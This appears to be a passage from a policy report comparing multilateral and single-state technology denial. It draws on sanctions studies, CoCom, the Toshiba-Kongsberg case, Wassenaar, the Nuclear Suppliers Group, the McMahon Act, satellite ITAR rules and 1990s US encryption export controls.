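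When the European Union or the Arab League imposed sanctions, its members were much less likely to bust them. The effect was especially notable for the EU, because its members were otherwise significantly more likely to bust sanctions. The United Nations, the Organisation of American States and its African counterpart had no such effect. Early and Spice attribute the difference to size. A smaller organisation can watch its members more closely, can more easily compensate those that lose trade, and is more likely to agree that sanctions are necessary.

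Early points out that the EU and the Arab League differ in many other ways, which makes size a more plausible explanation, but five organisations are too few to rule out others. The finding also covers only an organisation's own members. A smaller body's rules leave more states unbound, so it suits a technology that few countries can supply.

Peez (2026), in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide*, has a higher opinion of UN sanctions, writing that those mandated by the Security Council have a particularly promising record, although divisions in the council have made them rare. Both assessments can be right, since a target may give in to a UN demand for reasons other than lost trade. But Early and Spice's measure is more relevant to a technology ban.

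### The European Union against the United States

*How Many Hands to Make Sanctions Work?* (Weber and Schneider, 2020) comes closest to comparing a multilateral body with a single state. It examined sanctions threatened and imposed from 1989 to 2015 and found that the EU's succeeded more often than those of the United States. The study is also part of Weber's doctoral thesis, *The Imposition and Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2019).

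They do not conclude that the EU is better at applying pressure. An American president can impose sanctions by executive order, so targets tend to believe American threats, and those most willing to compromise give in early. The United States then imposes sanctions mainly on the governments that held out. EU threats are less credible because the member states have conflicting economic interests. The more their ties with a target differed, the less likely the EU was to impose sanctions, and the milder its sanctions were.

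A made-up example shows how far this can distort a success rate. Suppose a single state has disputes with 100 governments. Forty will give in to sanctions, or to a threat they believe, and each of the other 60 has a 10 per cent chance of giving in once sanctions begin. The state's threats persuade the 40. It then imposes sanctions on the other 60 and six give in, so its imposed sanctions have a success rate of 10 per cent.

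A group has the same 100 disputes, but nobody believes its threats, and its members agree to impose sanctions in only half of them. If those 50 targets include 20 of the willing governments and 30 of the stubborn ones, the group wins 23 concessions, a success rate of 46 per cent. By that measure the group looks more than four times as effective as the single state, although it has won half as many concessions.

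For technology controls, the EU's difficulty in adopting strong sanctions matters more than its higher success rate, because a rival can keep buying the technology while members disagree.

### Withholding as a separate aim

Peez distinguishes three purposes of sanctions: to coerce a target into changing its policy, to constrain what it can do, and to signal disapproval. Withholding technology is a form of constraint. Peez judges that sanctions have a poor record of coercion and a better one of constraint, which gets less attention because it is harder to observe. For example, the sanctions on Russia since 2022 have not ended its war in Ukraine, but the Russian military is arguably fighting less effectively than it would without them.

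Drezner's figures look different if the aim is to constrain the target rather than win concessions. Coalitions at the highest level of cooperation cost their targets 3.3 per cent of national product without an organisation's support and 3.7 per cent with it. Loose coalitions won the smallest concessions but did almost as much economic damage as organised ones. Economic damage is a crude guide to how well sanctions deny technology, however, because a country can lose a large share of its trade and still obtain the few hundred machines its weapons or chip industry needs.

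A newer paper, *The value of coalitions* in Economic Policy, simulates the sanctions on Iran and Russia. Coalitions can make sanctions more effective by coordinating them and leaving fewer opportunities for sanctions-busting. In the simulations, acting together also reduced the members' own economic losses from the sanctions on Russia, but a complete multilateral embargo on Iranian oil and gas increased them. Whether a coalition lowers or raises its members' losses therefore depends on the goods, and the losses from withholding chips could differ from both cases.

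Sanctions constrain a target only while the senders maintain them. In May 2026 the United States granted temporary waivers for purchases of Russian oil, to limit the economic damage from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. European governments complained, and Peez judges that the waivers weakened the constraint on Moscow. Within the EU, Hungary's former government and Slovakia's current one have also tried to soften the bloc's sanctions on Russia.

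Governments choose when to seek partners, which complicates all these comparisons. Wei (2023) models this choice, with the sender weighing the costs of forming a coalition. *Sanctions-Busting, Material Power, and Institutional Support for Economic Sanctions* argues that senders may turn to institutions when they expect other states to help the target. Consistent with this argument, Drezner's data show that cooperation was significantly more common when the target received outside help. If groups take on harder cases, their record understates their effectiveness. The bias can run the other way if governments join mainly when sanctions cost them little or seem likely to succeed.

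The third release of *The Global Sanctions Data Base* covers 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022 and marks each one as unilateral or multilateral. This allows larger comparisons, but researchers still have to explain why senders had partners in some cases and not in others.

A direct test of denial would follow weapons programmes instead of diplomatic disputes. It could measure how many years each country took to build a nuclear weapon or a long-range missile, and compare programmes that faced one supplier's ban with those that faced a group's ban. TIES includes disputes over weapons proliferation, but it measures success by whether the target gave way, which reveals little about how long its programme took. Even with the right measure, the sample would be small because few countries have attempted either weapon. Suppliers also probably watched the most advanced programmes most closely, so strict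 controls would coincide with the programmes closest to success, and a simple comparison could make those controls look useless or even harmful.

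## Export-control groups: CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Some groups of governments exist only to withhold technology, so their record bears more directly on this question than sanctions statistics, which mostly count concessions by the target. The longest case is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. *Revising export control lists* (2018) lists Wassenaar among today's major export-control regimes, alongside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and bodies for missiles and for chemical and biological materials.

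| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1949 to 1994 | Since 1996 | Since 1975 |
| Members | 7 at first, 17 at the end: most of NATO, Japan and Australia | 42, including Russia but not China | 48, including Russia and China |
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | None named | None named, but the rules exclude most states that refuse full nuclear inspections |
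| Needs every member's consent | Changes to the lists, and each sale of an embargoed item | Changes to the lists | Changes to the rules and lists, and exemptions |
| Enforcement | National law, with American pressure | National law | National law |
| Result | Probably slowed Soviet military technology, with many leaks | Shared lists without shared refusals | Broad restraint, with exceptions for India and Pakistan |

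### CoCom's unwritten agreement

The United States, Britain and France first discussed a joint embargo after the Second World War. They then approached other European governments, several of which doubted that an embargo was legal. The Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic test made the talks more urgent, and CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. By 1953 it had fifteen, including West Germany and Japan.

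CoCom's members never signed a treaty. A CIA paper describes the group as a "gentleman's agreement" with no charter and no standing in international law, and the Jamestown Foundation (2023) uses almost the same phrase. Secrecy suited governments that didn't want voters to see them discriminating against Soviet trade. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, West German officials said that if parliaments had to ratify CoCom, governments would have to defend the embargo in public, and France would probably refuse to acknowledge it at all.

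American money held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under a US law, the Battle Act, Washington threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but it never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted almost forty more years, so its members must have had other reasons to stay, though the 1979 study concluded that American interest kept it going. CoCom's voting rule made it a multilateral body, but in practice it often resembled a state-led coalition.

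### Lists and exceptions

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members seldom argued about weapons or nuclear material. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. Some of these goods were embargoed, so no member would sell them without the group's permission. Members could sell others in limited quantities, or sell them freely if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

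The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. By July 1958 it had fallen to 118, and it stayed at around 150 from 1969 to 1976. Members reviewed it every three or four years. For the 1979 review, each government had to submit proposals at least four months ahead, and others could answer with counterproposals. The members then negotiated a draft in two rounds. If all members accepted the draft, the new list took effect after 60 days.

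Adding or removing an item required unanimity. An expert panel defended the rule for additions but wanted to relax it for removals in the National Academies' 1987 study *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. A single objector could preserve a control that the other governments thought pointless, and those governments might then enforce it badly.

Unanimity therefore favoured exporters before a product came under embargo, and restriction afterwards, when any one member could stop another's sale.

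A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could take the case to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. The other members considered the item's technical specifications, the buyer, the stated use and whether the buyer could get an equivalent elsewhere. They rarely refused a request. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected to 30 of those.

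The low rejection rate probably understates the power of the veto. In 1976 members approved 84 per cent of requests by number, but only 36 per cent by value. Applicants withdrew requests worth another 42 per cent of the total, which suggests that some large deals failed without a formal refusal. Some companies may have withdrawn for purely commercial reasons, and others may never have applied because they expected a refusal.

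The United States wanted the strictest embargo but also made about half of the requests for exceptions, partly because its companies led the world in computers. Allies called this hypocrisy and suspected Washington of delaying their sales to help American firms. The National Academies panel looked for evidence of such abuse on its visits to Europe and Asia and found none. The United States did, however, miss CoCom's deadlines more than any other member. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, with extensions.

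CoCom could not punish anyone for ignoring its decisions. Members could claim a "national interest exception" to go ahead with a sale, but did so only about a dozen times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. Controlled goods could also reach rivals through countries outside the group. The National Academies panel called the monitoring of exports to such countries the weakest part of the system.

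### The tighter embargo on China

For several years CoCom's members treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union. During the Korean War they set up the China Committee (ChinCom) to restrict trade with China and North Korea. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe ChinCom's embargo as punishment for China's part in the war, whereas the controls on the Soviet Union were meant for a long competition.

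Members called the extra restrictions the "China differential". After the war, Britain wanted to expand its trade with China, and in 1957 it announced that it would apply only the Soviet-level controls. Most other members followed, while the United States kept its own near-total embargo until 1971. Britain could drop the stricter controls, even though one objection should have been enough to preserve them under the unanimity rule, because no member had a legal duty to apply them.

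By 1979 West German officials feared that CoCom might fall apart if it began to favour China over the Soviet Union. In 1985 the members agreed to handle exceptions for China more quickly, and the group survived.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began when Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, sought machines to shape submarine propellers. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and so harder to track. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki then approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation, and C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, acted as broker.

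In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could cut a propeller 30 feet across while moving along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, provided the computer controls and software.

CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a two-axis model to a civilian facility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that the controls it was supplying were for this simpler model. Both governments approved the exports. After the machines arrived, Kongsberg employees restored their full capability, according to the Christian Science Monitor. Toshiba Machine later sold four smaller machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million.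 It described them as drilling machines, and the ministry allowed the exports without question.

Accounts differ on how the deal came to light. In one, a Wako Koeki employee tried to blackmail his colleagues and then reported them to CoCom. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and connected this with other evidence.

*The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal, gives a chronology of what followed. The United States first raised the matter with Japan in 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. In December the United States returned with better intelligence, but Japan rejected it, relying on information from Toshiba itself. The United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Norway soon began a serious investigation, but Japan did so only after reports appeared in the American press. Japan admitted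 the breach between May and July, about a year after the first American approach. CoCom had no inspectors of its own who could have settled the question sooner.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. Toshiba Machine and two of its executives were later found guilty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Both governments tightened their export laws.

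The US Congress wanted to go further. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba imports (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*), but American companies that did business with Toshiba lobbied against the ban. The Reagan administration also opposed mandatory sanctions. In a September 1987 text (Reagan Library, 1987), the White House argued that the problem went beyond these two companies. Congress still passed a trade bill with sanctions in August 1988.

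Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. The American diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton points out in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that a widely repeated figure of $30 billion rested mainly on the exaggerated claim that the entire US nuclear submarine fleet would need replacing. US officials also contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale.

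The sale was one of many. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Much of this equipment went to military plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that Toshiba claimed French submarine equipment was already in the Soviet Union, and that some of its employees justified their own deal by saying other countries broke the rules too. An American ban could not have stopped any of these companies from selling their own machines. CoCom gave their governments a common rule, but it relied on licensing officials, who believed what exporters told them.

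### The pipeline disputes

The United States twice tried to stop its allies from supplying Soviet pipelines. In 1962 it wanted to block sales of large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany gave in and made several firms cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the NATO decision, and Italy and Japan also remained free to sell. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

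The second dispute concerned a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration banned American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. It also wanted CoCom to restrict such equipment, but the allies resisted because they had created CoCom to deny military technology, not to punish Soviet behaviour. In June 1982 the administration therefore extended its ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European companies that made equipment under American licences.

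European governments told their firms to honour the contracts. Even Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a close ally of Reagan, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Washington lifted the measures in November 1982. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, conclude in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the embargo left the Soviet Union almost unaffected.

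The same governments also agreed to strengthen CoCom during this period. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, they stopped granting the Soviet Union exceptions for embargoed goods. Their ministers met in January 1982 for the first time in 25 years, and by 1985 they had added robotics, chipmaking equipment and certain software to the controls. They also settled a ten-year argument about computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones.

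The United States got more from its allies by negotiating than by trying to impose its legal authority without their consent. The allies accepted restrictions on goods they considered militarily important, but refused to let American law govern their companies. The National Academies panel says the United States used "persuasion and pressure" to lead them to a broad set of controls, but it attributes the success of CoCom's revival to the alliance's shared belief that Soviet access to advanced Western technology was a military threat.

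### Did CoCom work?

Some of the best evidence comes from experts who thought the controls caused a delay. Philip Hanson, an authority on Soviet imports of Western technology, judged that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the US Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics were partly responsible for an American lead of two to five years. He was, however, assessing a policy he had helped to run.

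Other American officials thought that the Soviet Union was catching up because technology was getting past the controls. In the early 1980s the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets apply integrated circuits to weapons sooner than expected. It also reported that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Around a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. Using documents from a defector, the Defense Department calculated that this effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

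These estimates are hard to reconcile. Mountain's estimate of a two-to-five-year lead is less than half of what the Defense Department later gave for the mid-1970s. In 1986 the CIA put the gap in semiconductors at eight to nine years, well above the Defense Department's figure for about the same time. The estimates may describe different things, such as laboratory knowledge, factory output and electronics in finished weapons. No one can calculate from them how many years of delay CoCom caused.

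Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to hold the country back. Trying out new technology could make Soviet factory managers miss their production quotas. They also had few links with other industries that could supply parts or spread an innovation. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, the West was using newer technology.

Evidence from equipment the West sold openly supports this argument. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but in a 1975 survey 85 per cent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand, according to Merton. British exporters of chemical equipment had to rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and turning it three times anticlockwise. If Soviet industry struggled with technology it could buy legally, the embargo can't explain all of the industry's backwardness.

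The argument is weaker for the armed forces, which were CoCom's real target. The Soviet military had priority for money, equipment and the best engineers, and Lind and Mastanduno accept that it was reasonably good at innovation. The Defense Department also assumed in its figures that the Soviet military used what the KGB obtained. If stolen technology helped the military catch up, stopping more of the thefts would have slowed it down.

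Galeev and Sastry are more positive about CoCom, writing that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". But they also describe widespread smuggling, and much of their evidence concerns Soviet waste, such as how a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and even the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM computer. The National Academies panel called CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" after the reforms of the 1980s. Merton thinks the best indirect evidence in CoCom's favour may be how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against the controls.

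Mastanduno's view falls between these two. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, published in Texas National Security Review, he says controls are worth the effort if governments keep the list short, but make a "modest contribution" at best. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo. In the 1970s, relations between the superpowers improved, and exceptions to the embargo rose to more than a thousand in some years.

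The case for CoCom is stronger when the alternative is the United States acting alone. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. By the time he reversed the decision in April 1979, the Soviets were turning to other suppliers, and a French company eventually won the contract. The National Academies panel saw no workable substitute for CoCom, because CoCom's other members also supplied equipment as advanced as America's. James Noren, a former CIA economist, wrote that the agency had doubted that the controls were effective, partly because the United States often failed to get other countries to adopt them.

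In the 1979 study, European and Japanese officials said that abolishing CoCom would make some difference, "but not much". They said they would still restrict military technology under their own laws but would probably relax controls on dual-use goods. CoCom's main contribution may therefore have been to restrain sales of computers and machine tools, which its members had the strongest commercial reasons to allow.

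### Wassenaar: a common list without a common enemy

CoCom closed in 1994, after its main target, the Soviet Union, had dissolved. The Wassenaar Arrangement was designed for a period without a rival superpower. Many members had states such as Iran and North Korea in mind, but the agreement names no target. Russia and other former Soviet-bloc states joined, and India joined later.

Wassenaar's members share control lists, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale, a principle known as national discretion. If one member refuses to sell a listed machine to a particular buyer, it can report its refusal, but another member may still make the sale. Under CoCom, the first member could have blocked that sale. The machines that print the most advanced chips are listed, for example, yet Wassenaar does not require any member to withhold them from China.

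The members kept the unanimity rule for changing the lists, so any member can block new controls, although none can block another's exports. This combination of rules is the most permissive one for an exporting government.

Russia's membership makes the problem worse. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates to the lists, continued to sell sensitive goods to unstable destinations, and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. A group that includes a rival lets that rival vote on what the others restrict and learn something about their concerns. Russia could also block its own expulsion, because that would require a consensus.

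Other members have responded by adopting the same controls outside Wassenaar. From 2023 onwards, governments including Spain, France, Britain, Canada and Japan added items such as quantum computers and advanced chip technology to their national lists. In September 2024 the United States introduced similar controls and waived individual licences for many exports to countries with equivalent rules. In September 2025 the European Commission updated the EU's common list to include items that member states had supported but the international groups had failed to adopt. Until then, member states had to add such items one at a time under their national powers. Since 15 November 2025 all 27 member states have had to require a licence for these items, although each government still decides whether to grant it.

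These governments lost little by going around Russia. Although Russia could veto the controls, it is not a major supplier of most of this technology, so it could not replace the lost sales. The same approach would fail if the obstructing member were also a leading producer. Governments also adopt separate national lists at different times, so a buyer can turn to whichever country has yet to act, whereas CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once.

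Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, two American export-control specialists, have proposed a new formal group of like-minded states, called "CoCom's daughter", to coordinate controls on Russia, China and other authoritarian states. Lind and Mastanduno agree that such a body could align national rules and improve enforcement, but advise against it. Trade with the Soviet bloc never made up more than about 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A country such as South Korea might decline to join if it had to choose openly, and the United States would then be tempted to impose its own controls on that country's firms. The informal controls in place since 2023 avoid forcing this choice, but they also leave each government free to change its mind.

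### The Nuclear Suppliers Group: exceptions for partners

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that contained plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. The following year seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. One of the seven was the Soviet Union, which shared the American interest in preventing more countries from getting the bomb.

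The group published its first guidelines in 1978. They contain a "trigger list" of items, such as reactors and equipment for enriching uranium, that members may export only if the buyer accepts international inspections of them. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group tightened the rules. Most buyers now had to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. Members also agreed on controls for dual-use goods, and promised that before approving a sale another member had refused, they would consult that member. That promise is not legally binding, but it goes further than Wassenaar, which leaves export decisions to each member.

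The rules cut India off from most of the world's nuclear trade because it had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not open its military facilities to inspectors. India responded by building its own reactors, many derived from the Canadian design, and it tested more nuclear weapons in 1998. But it could not easily replace imported uranium, and by 2008 its reactors were running well below capacity for lack of fuel. The embargo therefore limited how much nuclear power India could produce, but it did not stop the country's weapons programme.

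By then the United States saw India as a partner, and in 2005 it had agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade. The deal needed an exemption from the group's rules, which every member had to accept. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several other countries wanted conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested another weapon. A first meeting in August 2008 failed to reach agreement. The group granted the waiver on 6 September, after heavy American lobbying and an Indian statement that repeated its voluntary halt to testing. The waiver provided for consultations if problems arose, but not for an automatic end to trade.

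The objectors had a veto but chose not to use it. To block the waiver, small states with little nuclear trade would have had to obstruct a major ally alone and indefinitely. The need for unanimity slowed the United States, and India had to place more of its civilian reactors under inspection as part of the wider agreement. But the waiver opened the Indian market to every supplier in the group, whereas an exception by a single state would have freed only that state's exports. France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India on 30 September, before the United States had completed its own.

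China took a different route to help Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty. When China joined the group in 2004, it had built one reactor at Chashma and had just signed a contract for a second, and the other members accepted that it would honour existing contracts. Several years later it agreed to build two more there. The United States argued that these needed an exemption, but China said that an agreement from before 2004 covered them. China later built two much larger reactors near Karachi, and work on a fifth at Chashma began in 2024. International inspectors have access to the reactors but not to Pakistan's military facilities.

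China did not ask for a vote, so it never had to win one. The other members could object, but they could not collectively find that China had broken the rules without China's own agreement. Russia had exposed the same weakness in 2001, when it shipped fuel to an Indian power station despite objections from nearly all the other members.

A group that works by consensus can therefore deny a technology to a member's partner only as long as that member cooperates. The other members may win conditions or delay if it asks permission, but if it relies on its own reading of the rules, they can only protest or put pressure on it outside the group. Members can still withhold what none of them wants to share. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its conditions for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs, by requiring, among other things, that recipients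 belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India kept its access to reactors and fuel, but the new rule excluded it from the most sensitive technology.

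## Controls imposed by one state alone: nuclear data, satellites and encryption

The records of CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group should be compared with those of real states, which can also leak secrets and make exceptions. Three American controls allow that comparison. The United States stopped sharing nuclear data in 1946, began to license commercial satellites as weapons in 1999, and restricted exports of strong encryption until about 2000.

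### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

Britain had joined the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War and expected to go on sharing its results. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to this in 1944, but Roosevelt never told anyone in his government, and the agreement was not carried out after his death.

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. The original bill would have allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, however, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and the authorities arrested a British physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic project. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" soon became "Control of Information". The final Act covered civilian as well as military data,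 and passing such data to a foreign government, even Britain's, could carry the death penalty. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

Supporters of the Act wanted to preserve the American lead in atomic weapons, especially over the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. Fuchs had acquired his information there before the Act took effect, so the Act came too late to protect it.

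Britain decided in secret in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested one in October 1952. It had begun contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, and ministers approved a plutonium plant that December, eight months before the Act. The UK government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme* describes the decision directly after the Act, which suggests that one caused the other, but the historian Margaret Gowing traced the decision to a feeling that a great power must have every major new weapon. Britain would probably have wanted a bomb anyway, but the Act took away the main alternative to building one alone.

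The cut-off made the work slower and more expensive. The Act blocked exports of uranium oxide, so Britain spent £5.5 million on its own plant to make uranium metal. British engineers wanted to cool their plutonium reactors with helium, but the United States, the main source, would not supply it for weapons, so they used air. But several British scientists remembered what they had learned at Los Alamos, and they copied the American plutonium bomb as closely as they could.

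A bargain that Britain and the United States discussed in 1949 gives one estimate of the delay. Britain would have stopped making bombs, and the United States would have stored some of its own in Britain under British control. If this had happened in 1950, Britain would have had usable bombs about three years before its air force received the first British-made one in November 1953. The effect on the number of bombs may have been larger. Britain had ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, when the United States had thousands.

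Britain was also behind on the hydrogen bomb. When weapons designers from the two countries met in September 1958, American officials judged that British two-stage devices matched what the United States had known in about 1954 or 1955. The Act did not cause all of this three- or four-year gap. Britain was so poor after the war that factories stopped work in early 1947 for lack of coal.

The United States also had to relax its strict law when Britain had something to trade. In 1947 Britain was receiving half of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, while the American programme was critically short of it. Under a deal in January 1948, the United States received all the Congo's uranium for two years and could draw on Britain's stockpile. In return it shared information in nine areas, including the design of some reactors. Later that year, Britain changed the layout of the graphite in its plutonium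 reactors on the advice of an American reactor specialist.

The Act may still have protected some secrets. Fuchs was head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, until his arrest in February 1950. Donald Maclean, another Soviet spy, handled atomic energy at the British embassy in Washington until 1948. If the United States had kept sharing everything with Britain, both men might have seen newer American work. The best argument for the cut-off is this risk, predicted by theory, that extra custodians create.

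The opposite argument is that the cut-off left two national weapons programmes where there might have been one. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes them as "separate, parallel". Brown concludes that Britain built its bomb partly because it distrusted the United States, so the Act encouraged the spread of weapons it was meant to prevent.

Cooperation returned in stages. Congress loosened the Act in 1954, and from 1957 the United States supplied bombs for British aircraft but kept the bombs in American custody and did not share their designs. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites in late 1957, American leaders felt more vulnerable and became more willing to share. The two countries signed a full agreement on 3 July 1958. The United States also had something to gain, since at the September meetings its designers learned of a British technique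 that was new to them.

### Satellites without American parts

Until the late 1990s the United States allowed China to launch American-made satellites. James Lewis says in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis that China used this work to improve its rockets. But the United States also gained, because dozens of its experts could inspect those rockets and monitor the launches.

Congress worried more about what China was learning. A new law put commercial satellites and their parts on the US Munitions List from March 1999, so exporting them required the same kind of licence as exporting arms. The United States also blocked satellite exports to China, including European satellites with American parts.

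The American munitions rules, called the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), reached further than the rules for ordinary dual-use goods. The dual-use rules can apply to a foreign product if at least 25 per cent of it is controlled American content, according to Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) in *Mind the Gap*. ITAR has no such minimum, so a single listed component could bring an entire European satellite under American control.

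European manufacturers could escape the rules by avoiding American components. The European Union subsidised companies that made replacements, and manufacturers began to advertise their satellites as "ITAR-free". By 2007 Chinese rockets were launching communications satellites that the Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space had marketed this way. China had regained access to Western-built satellites within about eight years. It also kept developing its Long March rockets, now among the most successful in the world.

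In the meantime, the ban kept China from launching most Western satellites, because they contained American parts, and China must have lost contracts as a result. The ban was better at keeping foreign business away from Chinese rockets than at stopping China from improving them.

Lewis says that American space companies lost market share and some small suppliers left the business, but he gives no figures. Estimates of the loss are hard to compare because the American share is much larger if it includes satellites for the US government, which buys mostly from American firms. Manufacturers sell only a few dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can change market shares. Demand also fell when the telecoms boom ended soon after the new rule began, and European subsidies would have helped American firms' competitors even without the rule. The lost sales of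 components are easier to attribute to the rule, since buyers would have had no reason to prefer an "ITAR-free" satellite if ITAR had not existed.

The 1999 change was difficult to reverse because Congress had written it into law. Congress later returned the decision to the president, and in 2014 most commercial satellites moved back to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list, but the ban on exporting them to China remained.

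### Encryption as a weapon

The United States put encryption on its munitions list in 1954, when armies were almost the only buyers. By the 1960s banks wanted it to protect money transfers, and by the 1990s anyone shopping online needed it. Officials still wanted to keep strong encryption away from foreigners so that American intelligence agencies could read their messages.

The rule depended largely on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 the National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the US government, agreed with a software trade association that companies could easily export products with 40-bit keys. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in just under two weeks. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would take nearly 2,300 years.

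Netscape, which made a popular web browser, therefore produced an American edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. The American edition was so inconvenient to obtain that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the international one. The rule was meant to weaken foreign encryption, but it also made Americans less secure.

Anyone determined to get strong encryption could do so. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that encrypts messages, and copies spread over the internet. The American government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence before he could publish his encryption software online. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal judge agreed that computer code was speech protected by the constitution. Foreign companies were meanwhile selling their own encryption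 products, and Lewis says they were displacing American software makers despite the Americans' early lead.

The government relaxed its encryption controls gradually. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 a private group built a machine for $250,000 that could break 56-bit encryption, so even the newly permitted products offered limited protection. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1999. In 2000 it allowed companies to export most retail software with keys of any length after a review, and made an exception for published source code.

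American software companies then overtook their foreign rivals, according to Lewis, so their losses were temporary.

The control on encryption probably did little to stop a foreign government or a skilled criminal, but it worked better against people who used whatever came with their browser. For several years it kept strong encryption from many ordinary users, which may have helped an intelligence agency that collects messages in bulk.

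Encryption controls were also less unilateral than those on nuclear data and satellites. CoCom had controlled encryption during the Cold War, and Wassenaar members kept similar restrictions, but these shared rules could not remove a program already on the internet.

### Quick to impose, slow to remove

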